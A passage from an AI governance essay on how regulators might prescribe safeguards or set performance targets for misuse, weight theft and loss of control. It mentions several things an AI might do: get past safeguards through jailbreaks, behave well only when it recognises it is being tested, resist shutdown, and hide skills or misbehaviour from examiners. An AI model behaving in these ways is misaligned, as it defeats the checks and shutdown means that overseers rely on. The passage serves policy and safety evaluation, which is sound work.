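For misuse, regulators have some safeguards they could prescribe and some measures they could use to set performance targets. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* reviews five practices that developers already use: filtering training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring, controlling access, and testing before release. Testers can measure how often attacks succeed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The scale is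 based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works, and how easy it is to use.

A regulator could therefore require filters on every conversation and set a maximum success rate in attack trials. The filter requirement would have made Anthropic's gap with contractors a clear violation. If systems that passed the trials kept failing against real users, the regulator should rely less on the target and restrict access more. If trial results predicted real misuse well, it could let developers choose more of their own safeguards.

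The case for prescribing safeguards is strongest for preventing theft of model weights. A regulator can't judge security by counting thefts, because they should be rare and a skilled thief may leave no trace. But banks, armed forces and intelligence agencies have long experience of protecting secrets, and RAND has already turned much of that knowledge into security levels for AI. Much less is known about what works against the most capable states. A regulator could require the measures for a chosen level and test them with mock attacks. If developers using other measures repeatedly withstood skilled mock attacks, a performance target could replace many of the required measures.

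Loss of control is the hardest case because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would show outsiders whether humans are losing their role in the work, but not whether a model would resist being shut down.

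No one knows a training method that reliably produces an aligned model, so a regulator cannot prescribe one. It can still require isolation, tamper-proof records and an external means of shutting a system down, because these limit the damage whether or not the model is aligned. Beyond that, it has to rely on safety plans and outside review, perhaps with a crude limit on capability to gain time. Such a limit would sometimes stop a harmless model, but that may be acceptable while nobody can tell which models are harmless.

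To test control better, researchers could extend the exercise of training copies of a model to hide a skill. They could train copies to hide misbehaviour and tell them that they were being examined. If independent teams reliably identified these copies as models became more capable, a regulator could begin to set a performance target for control.
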